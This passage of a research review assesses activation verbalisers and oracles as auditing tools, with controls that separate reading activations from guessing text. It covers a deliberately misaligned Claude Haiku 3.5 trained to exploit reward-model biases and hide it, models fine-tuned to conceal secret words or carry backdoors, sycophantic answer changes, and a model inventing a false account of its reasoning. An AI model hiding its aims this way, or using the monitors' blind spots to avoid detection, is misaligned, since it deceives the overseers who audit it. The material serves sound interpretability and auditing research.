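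The autoencoder did less well on the harmful fine-tunes, averaging 2.67 out of 5. An activation oracle got 3.18, and an older method that combines untrained patching, the logit lens and steering got 3.55. An auditor who could only question the two models got 1.80. The autoencoder's descriptions tended to open with a label such as "Blog-style article tone" and mention the subject only in passing, and the auditor then mistook the label for the main finding. This pattern probably comes from the warm start, since Claude's summaries describe genre and style in the same way.

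### When training on the target makes an oracle worse

Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found that training an oracle on a fine-tuned model's own activations made it worse at identifying that model's secret word. They fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to each hide one of five words, then trained oracles that differed only in which model supplied the activations. For models that gave helpful hints, an oracle trained on the original Qwen3-8B identified the secret word 94 per cent of the time. The rate was 71 per cent for an oracle trained on a model with a different secret and 35 per cent for one trained on a model with the same secret.

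The high scores may partly reflect clues in the text, because some of the activations came from responses in which the model was giving hints. But such clues can't explain why the oracle trained on the same secret did worse. A linear probe could still find the word in this oracle's own late layers, so the information was present in the oracle but missing from its answer. When Bersia and Gaintseva removed the oracle's fine-tuning from a group of middle layers, the word became more likely again. On a model with two secrets, "leaf" and "moon", the oracle trained on "leaf" gave "moon" a much higher probability than "leaf", and the oracle trained on "moon" did the reverse.

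The training targets are a likely cause of this failure. Activations from a model fine-tuned to hide the word "leaf" may carry a trace of it on every text, but the texts and answers the oracle has to produce rarely mention leaves. Training would nearly always penalise the oracle for reporting the trace, so it learns to ignore the content that fine-tuning added. Bersia and Gaintseva found where the failure occurs but didn't test this explanation, and their results cover one base model and five words.

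### An audit for a hidden aim

The most demanding test used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that Anthropic had deliberately misaligned. Its training included invented documents about a supposed Oxford study of 52 biases in reward models, which score answers during training. According to the documents, reward models give higher scores to recipes with chocolate and lower scores to advice to see a doctor. Further training taught Haiku to exploit 47 of these biases and conceal that it was doing so.

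An auditing agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to find the common cause of the model's odd habits, and succeeded if it established that the model knew these habits matched documented biases of reward models. Anthropic reports that agents with an autoencoder but no access to the training data succeeded in 12 to 15 per cent of attempts. Agents without an autoencoder succeeded in under 3 per cent, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, read the autoencoder's descriptions of the response and found one that mentioned "known reward model biases".

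The agents still failed at least 85 per cent of the time, and the autoencoder didn't significantly increase the number of odd habits they found. The researchers had also extended an earlier grading rubric, which undervalued reports that established the cause with evidence from inside the model. The extended rubric gave credit for such evidence, which an agent with an autoencoder is more likely to produce. The autoencoder raised the agents' success rate when they could search all the training data, though they seemed to look mainly at the later stages. It gave no benefit when they could search only the pretraining documents, where plain searching worked well.

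### Where the ability comes from

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained the audit's autoencoder on generic text with none of the invented documents in it. But they started both of its models as copies of the misaligned model, so the verbaliser already had the Oxford study in its weights. When given a vector about chocolate in a recipe, it could have recalled the study from those weights. They interpret the result as evidence that training draws out knowledge the audited model has. That may help an auditor in practice, but it isn't the same as reading the knowledge from an activation.

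The differences between layers give some evidence that the explanations depended on the vector. Explanations from autoencoders trained just before the middle of the model mentioned reward models, whereas those from autoencoders trained two thirds of the way through mentioned only particular biases. Earlier research had found a feature for reward-model bias around the middle but not later. If the verbaliser were only reproducing information stored in its own weights, the layer should matter less. A cleaner test would start the autoencoder from the ordinary Haiku 3.5 and apply it to the misaligned version.

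The reports of a user's language raise a similar question. Anthropic usually starts its autoencoders from early versions of the Claude models. If training already included the faulty examples by then, the verbaliser may have had the same tendency to identify users as Russian speakers. Knowledge in a verbaliser's weights can also cause errors. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues found that a more expressive verbaliser can be worse at recalling facts about a person from the target's activations, although earlier work had treated expressiveness as an advantage.

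The secret-word experiments rule out this source, at least for the word itself, because the verbalisers came from models that had never been given the secret word. Karvonen and colleagues' oracles had no reconstruction training either. Training on surrounding text and questions was enough for them to extract some information that no prompt contained, so the ability transfers to some extent.

An experiment with word analogies also supports transfer. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* combines three activations in the pattern of king minus man plus woman, which should give queen, to produce an activation that corresponds to no source text. At the position of the word itself, 80 to 87 per cent of descriptions named the expected answer, and almost none named the subtracted word. The rate was still 77 to 82 per cent in cases where the verbaliser never mentioned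 the answer when given the third word's activation alone. The verbaliser probably did not solve the analogy from words it had recovered, since descriptions that named neither of the added words gave the answer even more often.

The evidence that reconstruction training adds something is weaker. In the audit, mentions of reward models generally increased during this training, but they also spiked halfway through for reasons the researchers don't understand. Since this verbaliser already had the knowledge in its weights, the increase may only show that it learned to bring the subject up. A verbaliser can also reconstruct an activation well without naming the aim behind it.

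Training for reconstruction may even discourage reports of an aim that is always present. If the aim leaves the same trace in every activation, that trace is part of the mean activation, and the reconstructor can reproduce it without the description. But mentioning an aim that is active only at certain tokens can improve the reconstruction there. This is consistent with the audit, in which most mentions of reward models occurred at the token that opens the assistant's turn.

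Researchers could separate these explanations by testing verbalisers before and after reconstruction training, using secrets that neither version has in its weights. Tests without the activation would help detect guesses.

### Information that may resist words

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also raise the possibility that activations hold information a verbaliser can't express. Their example is a backdoor, a hidden rule that changes a model's behaviour when a trigger appears. Such a model may be unable to describe its trigger, even when mechanistic methods can detect it. They aren't sure an autoencoder would reveal such information, but they haven't found this to be an obstacle in their audits so far.

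A verbaliser might fail to name a trigger even if the information can be put into words. On a text without the trigger, the activation may contain nothing about it, because the rule is in the weights and hasn't been used. When the trigger appears, a description might quote it as an ordinary phrase and not mention its effect. The failure shows a limit on what the verbaliser can express only if the activation marks the phrase as special and the verbaliser can't learn to report this.

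That last condition is hard to establish. Chalnev's first verbaliser couldn't name languages, but a wider training corpus largely fixed this. For backdoors, researchers could train a verbaliser on many models with known triggers and test it on new ones. If the verbaliser still failed where a probe succeeded, the case that some information is hard to put into words would be much stronger.

Describing a single activation also cannot answer some questions, such as how representations combine across layers or what algorithm the model runs. However, a verbaliser might read nonlinearly stored information that a linear probe or a sparse autoencoder could miss.

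## Controls that separate reading the activation from guessing the text

A verbaliser can give the right answer without having read it from the activation. It may have recovered part of the source text and worked out the answer itself, or relied on prior knowledge. Suppose the source text says that Maria had 12 apples and lost 5, and the verbaliser reports that she has 7 left. If the target model did the subtraction, the vector may hold the 7, and the verbaliser only has to report it. If the vector holds just the 12 and the 5, the verbaliser can subtract them itself. If the verbaliser recovers only that the text is a simple arithmetic problem about apples, it may write 7 because small numbers are common answers to such problems.

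The output is the same in all three cases. To tell them apart, researchers have to change something and see whether the answer changes too:

| What changes | Verbaliser reads the result | Verbaliser recovers the text and subtracts | Verbaliser guesses from habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| The target model miscalculates and gets 8 | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| Maria gives away 4 apples instead of 5 | 8 | 8 | 7 |
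| The verbaliser gets no activation | No basis for an answer | No basis for an answer | 7 |

### Questions that the text already answers

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues examined six sets of questions that earlier researchers had used to evaluate verbalisers. Each question asks for a fact about something in the source text, such as a country's currency, the company that makes a product or the sport an athlete plays. They tested Patchscopes, which is untrained and receives one activation, and a verbaliser that was trained on the LatentQA data and receives the activations of every token. For comparison, they gave an ordinary copy of the same model only the source text and the question.

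| Model | LatentQA verbaliser | Patchscopes | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64% | 38% | 64% |
| Ministral-8B | 61% | 27% | 68% |

On average, neither verbaliser beat the model that just read the text. The LatentQA verbaliser did better on Llama's two sets of questions about athletes. On naming the sport, for example, it scored 84 per cent and the text-reading model scored 76. But an answer counted only if it appeared in the first 20 tokens, which favours a verbaliser that has learned to answer briefly.

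The text-only scores show that these questions can be answered without anything the target model added to its input, but not where the verbaliser's answers came from. The verbaliser does seem to need something from the vector, because when Li and colleagues trained Ministral to read Llama's activations, it got no currencies right, although it gets 85 per cent right from the text. Since Ministral can usually name the currency when it is given the country, it probably failed to recover the countries' names from the activations.

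When an ordinary Llama model answered from text reconstructed from all of Llama's activations, it did at least as well as the LatentQA verbaliser on four of the six sets and worse on the two about athletes. A verbaliser could therefore produce most of LatentQA's results just by recovering the text.

With a single activation, Patchscopes clearly beat this text-inversion baseline on three of the six sets. However, the standard scoring for Patchscopes is generous, because the researchers insert the vector at each layer of the verbaliser in turn and count a question as answered if any output contains the answer. When they took the vector from layer 15 and inserted it at only one layer, Patchscopes scored between 6 and 16 per cent, and text inversion did better on nearly every set. Much of Patchscopes' advantage may therefore come from the extra attempts.

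### Knowledge that only one of the models has

To separate the target model's knowledge from the verbaliser's, Li and colleagues fine-tuned target models on biographies of invented people, each with a country of origin and five favourites, such as a food and a board game. The prompt contained only a person's name, and the verbaliser had no access to the biographies, so it couldn't get the answers from the text or from its own training.

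The LatentQA verbaliser apparently inferred people's attributes from their names instead of reading them from the activation. In the original data, the attributes fitted stereotypes associated with the names. The verbaliser named the right country 72 per cent of the time, compared with 36 per cent for an ordinary model given only the name. The researchers then shuffled the attributes among the people and trained a new target on the result. The verbaliser's score fell to 3 per cent, and its answers for this target matched the original attributes better than those the target had learned.

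In a third version, the attributes were made up, and both verbalisers scored zero on every question. This version may be too hard, because a verbaliser would have to produce an invented word it had never encountered. The shuffled version is the fairer test because it uses real foods and countries, and the LatentQA verbaliser scored between 0 and 8 per cent on it.

The researchers then trained the verbaliser on the invented people as well, using more people but at most ten possible values for each attribute. Finally, they gave this knowledge to the verbaliser but not to the target. The table averages their results over the six attributes.

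| Which model knows the invented people | Patchscopes | LatentQA verbaliser |
|---|---|---|
| Only the target | 0% | 0% |
| Both | 35% | 24% |
| Only the verbaliser | 37% | 27% |

The target had never learned the preferences in the last row, so a faithful verbaliser should score zero there. Instead, both verbalisers scored about as well as when the target had learned them. Lucky guesses from the short lists of values must account for some of these scores, especially for Patchscopes, which made many attempts, but both verbalisers were still describing preferences that the target did not have.

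A linear probe on the activations of the target trained on the biographies got 25 per cent right. The probe itself was not trained on them, so this is better evidence that the activations carry some of the information about the people, though not much. Li and colleagues conclude that a verbaliser may need training on the same kind of data as the target before it can report what the target has learned. If so, verbalisers would be of little use for finding out what an unfamiliar model has learned.

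The activation oracles of Karvonen and colleagues are an exception to this conclusion. They had no training on the invented people either, yet on a remade version of the shuffled test they scored about 14 per cent with open models, higher than an untrained verbaliser. The oracles had a broader training mixture than the LatentQA verbaliser, but the data and most of the models also differed, so the cause of the better results is uncertain. Karvonen and colleagues couldn't train a probe for comparison, because often only three to five people shared any given attribute. It is therefore unclear whether the score was limited by the oracles or by how faintly the activations encoded the attributes.

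### Activation oracles on safety tasks

In *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) tested oracles on ordinary models with no planted secrets. They used the released oracles for Qwen3, took activations from the middle layer, and tried to design tasks on which recovering the nearby words wouldn't help.

In the clearest control, the target model worked on puzzles with or without a necessary piece of information. One complete prompt gave a swimming pool's length and width, while the incomplete version gave only its floor area. The researchers found 54 neutral phrases in the model's reasoning, such as "That means we only need to", and asked the oracle whether the model was missing any information.

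| Prompt | Words at the point being read | Oracle reports missing information |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | The model's own | 59% |
| Incomplete | The model's own | 78% |
| Incomplete | Copied from the reasoning on the complete prompt | 57% |

When the words were identical, the oracle gave the same verdict for the complete and incomplete prompts in 53 of 54 cases. It never identified what was missing. The higher rate in the middle row, where the model's words differed, also suggests that the oracle was responding to the words rather than to the model's confusion.

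Jakkli and colleagues didn't train a probe on these activations, so the activations may not have encoded the confusion. An activation at a neutral phrase depends on the whole prompt, but the model may use it mainly to finish the sentence.

The sycophancy test did include a probe. It used prompts for which Qwen3-32B reliably changes its answer when the user hints at a preference, then justifies the new answer without mentioning the user. On ten prompts with the hint and ten without, the oracle's AUC was 0.60 when it received the activations of the whole reply. AUC is the chance that a method ranks a random sycophantic reply above a random ordinary one, so guessing gives 0.5. The probe reached 0.77, but on the same examples it was trained on, so its lead is probably exaggerated.

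Bauer and colleagues think poor results on such tasks are largely due to poor calibration. On their own sycophancy task, the original oracle got only half of its yes-or-no answers right because it tended to say "no" whatever the question. When they compared the probabilities it gave to "yes" and "no", its AUC was 0.83. This is a good reason not to judge oracles by accuracy alone. But a bias toward "no" explains the earlier AUC of 0.60 only if that AUC was calculated from the oracle's written answers instead of its probabilities.

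The oracle did worse on arithmetic. When Jakkli and colleagues asked it which number the target was about to give, it kept answering 10 or 12, whether the true answer was 138 or −8369. They note that the right number might still have ranked high among the oracle's possible answers, but they didn't check.

### Why the model changes its mind

Reasoning models often stop and reconsider, typically with the word "Wait". Jakkli and colleagues collected 2,300 such moments from arithmetic problems, choosing cases where the preceding words didn't make the reason obvious. For example, the model might conclude that the result is −4006 and then decide to check the last step. The oracle had to use a few activations around this point to explain the change.

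About 10 per cent of the oracle's answers were correct and specific. After the researchers removed those that a language model could also give from the preceding text, roughly 100 remained, or 4 to 5 per cent of the total. A model given only the few words at the point in question got none of 181 cases right, but got 51 right when it was also given the user's prompt. The oracle did better than this model in both conditions, so it was getting information from the activations beyond the words at those positions.

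The researchers rewrote the earlier reasoning so that the model would reconsider for a different reason, but kept the words at the point of reading the same. In one case, the model had checked that 17 × 23 = 391 with an algebraic identity. In the edited version it checked the last digit, and the oracle's answer changed from algebraic identities to digits. Across 15 cases, the oracle updated its answer correctly in 8, failed to update it in 5 and changed it to a wrong answer in 2. But all eight correct updates repeated a word from just before the point of reading, such as "digit".

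An answer that mentions digits is weak evidence of whether it was read from the activation or guessed from the text. If the model is reconsidering because of the last digit, a faithful answer and one copied from the nearby text would both mention digits. Distinguishing them would require a new reason that the nearby words don't name.

Scores also depend on how many activations the oracle receives. On a similar task with a smaller Qwen3 model, Bauer and colleagues scored the original oracle at 1.26 out of 5 with one activation and 2.10 with the activations of the last 50 tokens. The target model itself scored below 2.10 when it answered from the full text. More activations make the text easier to recover, but recovering the text alone can't explain why the oracle outscored a model that already had all of it. The oracle's training in answering questions might explain the difference.

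### Censored topics

Qwen3 models have information about some subjects that are politically sensitive in China but give evasive or false answers about them. Jakkli and colleagues hoped an oracle could report the withheld information. They asked it three questions about each of three topics. As controls, they repeated the questions without giving the oracle activations, and also put them to an ordinary Qwen3 model that was given the conversation as text.

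| Topic | Oracle with activations | Oracle without activations | Ordinary model with the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falun Gong | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Tiananmen | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Uyghurs | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

The figures count answers that detected censorship. With so few questions, the columns don't differ reliably, but the oracle clearly didn't need the activations. It is itself a fine-tuned Qwen3 model and knows the same facts. It revealed them more readily than the original, probably because training it to answer all kinds of questions had weakened its censorship. Without the middle column, an auditor could have mistaken the oracle's knowledge for the contents of the target's activations.

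### Where some signal remained

The oracles did better on tasks closer to their training. When predicting the words before an activation, they scored 0.45 on F1, a measure of overlap, compared with 0.20 for a language model that saw only the words at the same positions. For the words after it, the oracles scored 0.38 and the language model 0.30. When choosing among four possible reasons for a change of mind, the oracle was right 66 per cent of the time and the language model 47 per cent, but the test had only 15 questions, so the gap is about three answers.

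The most convincing success came when Jakkli and colleagues added a weak "pirate" vector to the target's activations. The target's reply was nearly identical to its usual one, and a language model given the reply did not detect the change. The oracle described the target as "contemplating the mysteries of the sea and the wonders of the ocean". Neither the text nor the question contained anything about the sea, so this description must have depended on the added vector.

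Even this result may not carry over to ordinary use. Jakkli and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning a model on a narrow task may work like adding a constant vector to its activations. If so, oracles would be good at finding planted secrets and bad at following a model's reasoning, which matches most published results.

They consider the study a meaningful setback for the released oracles but remain optimistic about the approach. They attribute its limits to the training data and methods rather than to a fundamental ceiling. They recommend training on reasoning instead of web text, rewarding an oracle for expressing uncertainty, and covering more tasks that matter for safety. Bauer and colleagues have since tried some of this. Their oracle's score for avoiding vague answers rose from 0.076 to 0.205, where 0 is chance, but it still often makes things up, and extra training on particular tasks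 did not make it outperform a simple linear probe. Better data seems to help, but the gains so far are modest.

### The controls and their limits

| Control | What a pass rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| **No activation.** Ask the same question without the vector | The question and the verbaliser's own knowledge are enough | The vector may supply only a topic or a name, and the verbaliser the rest |
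| **Shuffled activation.** Use a vector from a different text | Any vector would produce the same answer | The verbaliser may still recover the text and reason from it |
| **Text-only reader.** Give another model the source text | A reader of that ability can answer from the text | A stronger reader might succeed |
| **Text inversion.** Recover the text from the same activations, then answer from it | The text that this method recovers is enough | A better method might recover more |
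| **Same text, different weights.** Run one text through models with different knowledge | The text explains the difference in the answers | The target may not use the information |
| **Probe.** Train a classifier on the same activations | The information is absent, so a wrong answer is the verbaliser's fault | The target may not use the information |
| **Causal edit.** Change what the description mentions and observe the target | The description has nothing to do with the target's behaviour | The edit may also change things that the description doesn't mention |

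The first two controls are easy to run, so any test of a verbaliser could include them. A shuffled activation is usually the better of the two, because a verbaliser that has always received a vector may behave strangely without one. It works best when the two texts are closely related, because a verbaliser that recovers only the topic will then give the same answer for both.

The result of a text-only comparison depends on which model reads the text. Bazzani and Mossing had Qwen3-8B guess a blogger's age, the period of a piece of old prose and the native language of an essay's writer. With almost all of 32 wordings of the question, it did better from an autoencoder's descriptions of Qwen3-8B's activations than from the text. But Claude Opus 4.8, given only the text, did much better than Qwen3-8B did with the descriptions. The descriptions made explicit information that questions about the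 text couldn't elicit from Qwen3-8B, but an auditor with access to Opus wouldn't have needed them.

Denamganaï argues that a reader of activations can beat a reader of the transcript only on content that the activations hold and the input doesn't, such as a secret learned in fine-tuning. This is true for an ideal reader who misses nothing in the transcript, but a description of the activations may also save a real reader work or help them notice something easy to overlook.

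A text-inversion baseline takes the most work of the comparisons because it needs a separate model to recover the text, although AVPO already includes this step.

One weakness of probes is that a powerful enough one can learn to do a task itself. A simple linear probe is less likely to, but it can miss information stored nonlinearly, so its successes are more informative than its failures.

### Which methods have passed

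Patchscopes and the LatentQA verbaliser have the weakest record. Neither beats a text-only reader on average when answering the questions about countries and athletes, and both reported facts about invented people that the target model had never learned. Both depend on their input to some extent. For LatentQA, the evidence is that Ministral failed with Llama's activations.

Activation oracles have passed the text-only control on weak steering and on explanations of why a model reconsiders, but failed the no-activation control on censored topics. Karvonen and colleagues also found that a simple prompt detects a model's false statements well, so an oracle may add little there, even though it can detect them from a single activation. The secret words are the best evidence in the oracles' favour, because neither the prompts nor the oracles' training revealed them.

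Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, provide the cleanest test that compares models with different weights. They fine-tuned copies of four open models to conceal the word "moon", "ship" or "snow", then applied the autoencoders released for the original models without training them further. All the copies of a given model received the same prompts, which contained none of the three words. At the positions where the text was identical, between 12 and 25 per cent of the descriptions contained the copy's own secret word, and at most 2.8 per cent contained another copy's word. Because the text and the verbaliser were the same, the difference must have come from the activations.

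Bersia and Gaintseva tested activation oracles on a stricter set of secret-keeping models and got a very different result. When the models were giving hints, an oracle trained on the original model named the hidden word in 28 to 44 per cent of its answers. When every model was given the same text, the oracle named the word in none of 125 answers. Either the wording of the hints helped the oracle, or these models represent the word strongly only while hinting at it.

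Natural language autoencoders have also passed some causal tests on Claude, in which editing descriptions of a planned rhyme and a reward rule changed the model's output. Such tests are hard to run on activation oracles because they have no reconstructor to turn an edited answer back into a vector. Researchers can only change the activation first and check whether the oracle's answer changes to match, as with the pirate vector.

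Autoencoders do less well when compared with probes, as Chalnev showed, or with text-only readers. Bazzani and Mossing cite a study by Karvonen, Ong and colleagues in which several methods, including autoencoders, were no better than the transcript alone for predicting whether an edit to the prompt would change a model's behaviour.

No method seems to have passed all seven controls on a single set of questions. Li and colleagues suggest building tests from inputs on which the target and the verbaliser would give different answers. If the verbaliser switches to the target's answer when it receives the target's activations, it is probably reading them. For the apples, the test would use sums that the target gets wrong and the verbaliser gets right, and check whether the verbaliser reports the target's wrong answer.

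## The model's own behaviour as the target

Researchers can run an experiment on the target model and train a verbaliser to state the result, instead of taking labels from the text. Nobody has to annotate anything, and the labels can differ between two models that process the same text.

### Three experiments that produce labels

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li and colleagues train explainers to answer three kinds of question about a fixed target model. The training uses the usual cross-entropy loss, with the result of an interpretability procedure as the correct answer.

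One question asks which inputs activate a direction $v$ at layer $\ell$. The direction's activity at a token is its dot product with the activation there. To score a candidate description $E$, a second language model, the simulator, sees the description and a text and predicts where the direction will be active. The best description is the one whose predictions $\hat a$ correlate most closely with the real activity:

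$$\arg\max_E\; \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\mathrm{corr}_t\big(\langle h_{\ell,t}(x),v\rangle,\ \hat a(x,t,E)\big)\Big].$$

For training, they took existing machine-written descriptions of sparse-autoencoder directions from Neuronpedia, a public database.

Another question concerns activation patching. The researchers run the target model on $x$, such as "Paris is the capital of", but replace an activation with the one from a second text $x'$, such as "Rome is the capital of":

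$$\mathcal{M}\big(x;\ h_{\ell,t}(x)\leftarrow h_{\ell,t}(x')\big).$$

The explainer receives the first text, the position of the swap and the inserted vector. It must predict whether the target's answer changes and, if so, what it changes to. Each swap covers about a quarter of the layers, because swaps at a single layer rarely change the answer.

The remaining question is how the target model's answer changes without part of the input. Li and colleagues add a hint such as "The answer is B" to a multiple-choice question, then run the model with and without the hint. The explainer sees only text here, so it learns to predict the model's behaviour rather than to read its activations.

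Each target avoids an assumption behind text-derived targets but needs another in its place:

| Target | Assumption it avoids | Assumption it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs that activate a feature | A summariser selects the same content as the target model | The feature is a meaningful unit, and the texts that activate it show what it means |
| Output after a swap | What the activation retains is what the model represents | A vector from another text reveals the normal role of the one it replaces |
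| Output after a removal | Content matters to the model because the text contains it | The model otherwise treats the shortened text as it treats the full one |

An explainer can predict a model's behaviour without identifying its cause. For example, when swapping in a vector changes the model's answer about Maria's apples from 7 to 8, the explainer can predict the new answer by subtracting 4 from 12 itself, whether or not the vector encoded the 8.

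The labels also cover only the interventions that researchers ran. If the target model stores Tom's name at two positions, replacing either one alone may leave the output unchanged. The explainer then learns that neither matters, although replacing both would change the output.

### What the explainers learned

The feature explainer did more than look up similar examples. Copying the description of the closest training feature scored 58.5 out of 100 with the judge model, while the explainer scored 76.2.

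Measured labels can still be wrong. Li and colleagues examined 100 of the explainer's descriptions that received the lowest mark, and found that only about 27 were clear errors by the explainer. In over 40 cases, the reference label was vague or incorrect. For example, one feature was active on phrases like "rather than" and "not", but its label mentioned technical terms about computation. The explainer correctly described it as marking contrasts. The explainer's descriptions also scored slightly higher than the reference labels on the simulator's measure, 45.1 against 43.3. Random errors in the labels seem to do limited harm, because the explainer can't learn a pattern from them. A consistent bias in the labelling model would be harder for the explainer to avoid learning.

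The table shows how often explainers gave the entire correct answer on the other two tasks. One column gives the results when Li and colleagues trained the explainer without the inserted vector.

| Target | Explainer | Swap | Swap, without the vector | Removed hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B | 64.0% | 59.9% | 83.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 54.1% | – | 58.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 48.6% | 45.2% | 63.8% |
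| Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | 41.7% | – | 56.7% |

Untrained Qwen3-8B got only 5 per cent of the swaps and 9 per cent of the hints right, so training clearly helped. But withholding the vector lowered the explainers' accuracy by only three or four points, which means most of their success on swaps didn't depend on reading it.

The question format probably explains part of this. Each prompt lists possible answers, and the explainer is told which token the swap affects. Sometimes that token is the correct answer for the second text. In Llama's training data, 1,339 swaps at such tokens changed the output and apparently none left it the same, so an explainer can learn to predict a change from the position alone. Li and colleagues balanced the data to reduce such shortcuts, but some evidently remain.

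### Explaining oneself and explaining another model

In all four comparisons in the table, a model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did. Li and colleagues interpret this as privileged access, meaning that a model trained to explain its own computations is more accurate than other models trained to explain the same computations.

For the swaps, Qwen3-8B without the vector predicted its own answers better than Llama did with the vector, so the advantage can't come mainly from reading the vector. An explainer that starts as a copy of the target already tends to answer the underlying questions as the target does, which helps it predict the target's output. This would also help with hints, since predicting the answer without the hint is much like answering the question.

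The feature descriptions test the reading of vectors more directly. Here, Llama-3.1-8B was the target for every explainer:

| Explainer | Unseen features, judge's score | Whole activations, simulator's score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, untrained conversion | 63.9 | 12.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, pretrained conversion | 74.1 | 33.8 |

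Llama-3-8B explained the target model's features as well as the target itself did. Its activations are nearly the same as the target's, with an average similarity of 97 per cent. The larger Llama model needs a matrix to convert the target's vectors to its own format. When Li and colleagues trained this matrix in advance to match the two models' activations, the score on whole activations rose from 12.6 to 33.8. An explainer therefore seems to benefit from using a similar format to the target's rather than from being the same model. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) makes the same argument about activation oracles, that a model works in its own representational space by design, while another model first has to learn a translation.

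With enough training, the translation can be good. In *Universal Activation Verbalizer*, a Qwen3-4B decoder reading Llama-3.1-8B's activations scored 0.274 on word overlap with the reference answers, compared with 0.286 for Llama itself. In AVPO, the Qwen decoder finished slightly ahead of Llama. Both methods use a much larger adapter than Li and colleagues' matrix, and *Universal Activation Verbalizer* trains it on hundreds of thousands of texts before training on any questions. Self-explanation needs less data to get started. With 0.8 per cent of the training features, Llama reached 71 per cent of its final judge score on its own features, and Qwen only 35 per cent.

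These results are compatible because the tasks differ. In *Universal Activation Verbalizer* and AVPO, the task is to state the content of the text, which any capable model can do once it has recovered that content. A feature description or the result of a swap may depend on properties of the target model that another model doesn't share.

Evidence from behaviour alone is mixed. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their own behaviour and each other's. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other model predicted its own. But *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that others predict a model's behaviour better from its own explanation of its answer than from an explanation by a model of another family that gave the same answer. Those explanations came from ordinary prompting,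 so the result doesn't show whether explanations from a model trained on the target's behaviour would help as much.

When the explainer and the target are the same model, training on explanations can also change the behaviour that the labels describe. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on labels from its original version, with a penalty for changing its other answers, but its behaviour still drifted somewhat. Where the old and new behaviour required different explanations, the model described the new behaviour in 79 per cent of cases for hints, 82 per cent for flattering judgements and 63 per cent for refusals. Without the penalty, its explanations matched the old behaviour better.

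Guo and colleagues also swapped activations in the model trained with the penalty. Swaps that changed its answer to a hinted question tended to change its explanation in the same direction, with a correlation of 0.89. Without the penalty, the correlation was 0.53. The penalty seems to have led the model to use some of the same computation for answering and explaining.

A model trained on correct labels can learn to report an internal signal correctly without using that signal. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) describes this happening in ordinary supervised training. Changing the signal during training reduced the problem, because the correct report then depended on the signal itself.

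### A short list of concepts

Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, limit what a verbaliser receives. Their encoder has a dictionary of 32,768 directions, called concepts, and passes on only the 16 strongest at each token:

$$\mathbf{a}' = \mathbf{W}_{\mathrm{emb}}\,\mathrm{TopK}\big(\mathbf{W}_{\mathrm{enc}}\,\mathbf{a}+\mathbf{b}_{\mathrm{enc}}\big).$$

$\mathrm{TopK}$ sets all but the 16 largest values to zero, and the other matrices convert to and from concepts. A decoder, which starts as a copy of the target model, receives $\mathbf{a}'$ and a question. The encoder does not receive the question, so its concepts have to be useful for many questions.

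Most of the training signal still comes from text. The target model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, processes 32 tokens of a web page. The encoder receives the activations from the last 16, and the decoder predicts the page's next 16 tokens. Huang and colleagues expected training on the target's own predictions to work better, but in a smaller experiment the interpretability of the concepts stopped improving sooner than with text.

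Behaviour matters more in the second stage, where the decoder learns to describe what the target assumes about a user. Each training conversation comes with a stated user attribute, such as marital status, but the researchers keep the conversation only if the target's answers to several questions consistently reflect that attribute. This filter improves on taking the label from the prompt because it requires the target to have acted on the information. It still assumes that the user-message activations given to the encoder contain that information.

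The decoder hadn't trained on gender or age, but when tested on them it eventually matched a LatentQA decoder that received the full activations. The concepts were sometimes only indirectly related to the answer. For example, for one user whom the target model classified as male, the relevant concepts were the names "Jeff" and "Luis".

Huang and colleagues also gave the target a difficult question about prime numbers, along with a "top-secret shortcut" that contained the answer. When asked how it had found the answer, the target made up a clever method. The decoder often reported the shortcut, most reliably with the 16-concept limit removed, and LatentQA did almost as well. But the shortcut was in the user's message, so a decoder could report it just by recovering the text. The same applies to prompts that disguise a harmful request. On average, the decoder recognised these requests more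 often than LatentQA or the target itself, though results varied widely between disguises.

A test with injected concepts avoids this problem. The researchers added a vector for a concept, such as oceans, to activations from the message "Hi." Although the decoder had not been trained on altered activations, it named a directly relevant concept much more often than LatentQA or the target model did.

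The limit of 16 concepts doesn't alone prevent text inversion. Choosing 16 concepts out of 32,768 can convey about 196 bits per token, even ignoring the concepts' strengths, and identifying a token in Llama's vocabulary takes only about 17 bits. The limit does help a person inspect which concepts were available for an answer.

Such checks vary in strength. About half of the decoder's outputs gave concern about legal liability as the reason the target refused harmful requests, and a concept related to legal contexts was active in 48 of 50 cases. But that concept's description also mentions full stops and future events, so it may be active on many harmless prompts too. The evidence is better for the decoder's explanation of errors such as judging 9.11 to be larger than 9.9. About 30 per cent of its outputs mentioned dates, date concepts were active in over 90 per cent of cases, and earlier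 researchers had corrected the error by suppressing neurons related to dates.

### Training the target model to be readable

In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Hiskias Dingeto argues that better training for verbalisers can't solve the problem if the activation lacks the content they are supposed to report. The argument begins with a test of individual claims. Dingeto changes one claim $c$ in a description $z$ and measures the drop in reconstruction score:

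$$\Delta\tilde r(c)=\tilde r(z)-\tilde r(z_{\neg c}).$$

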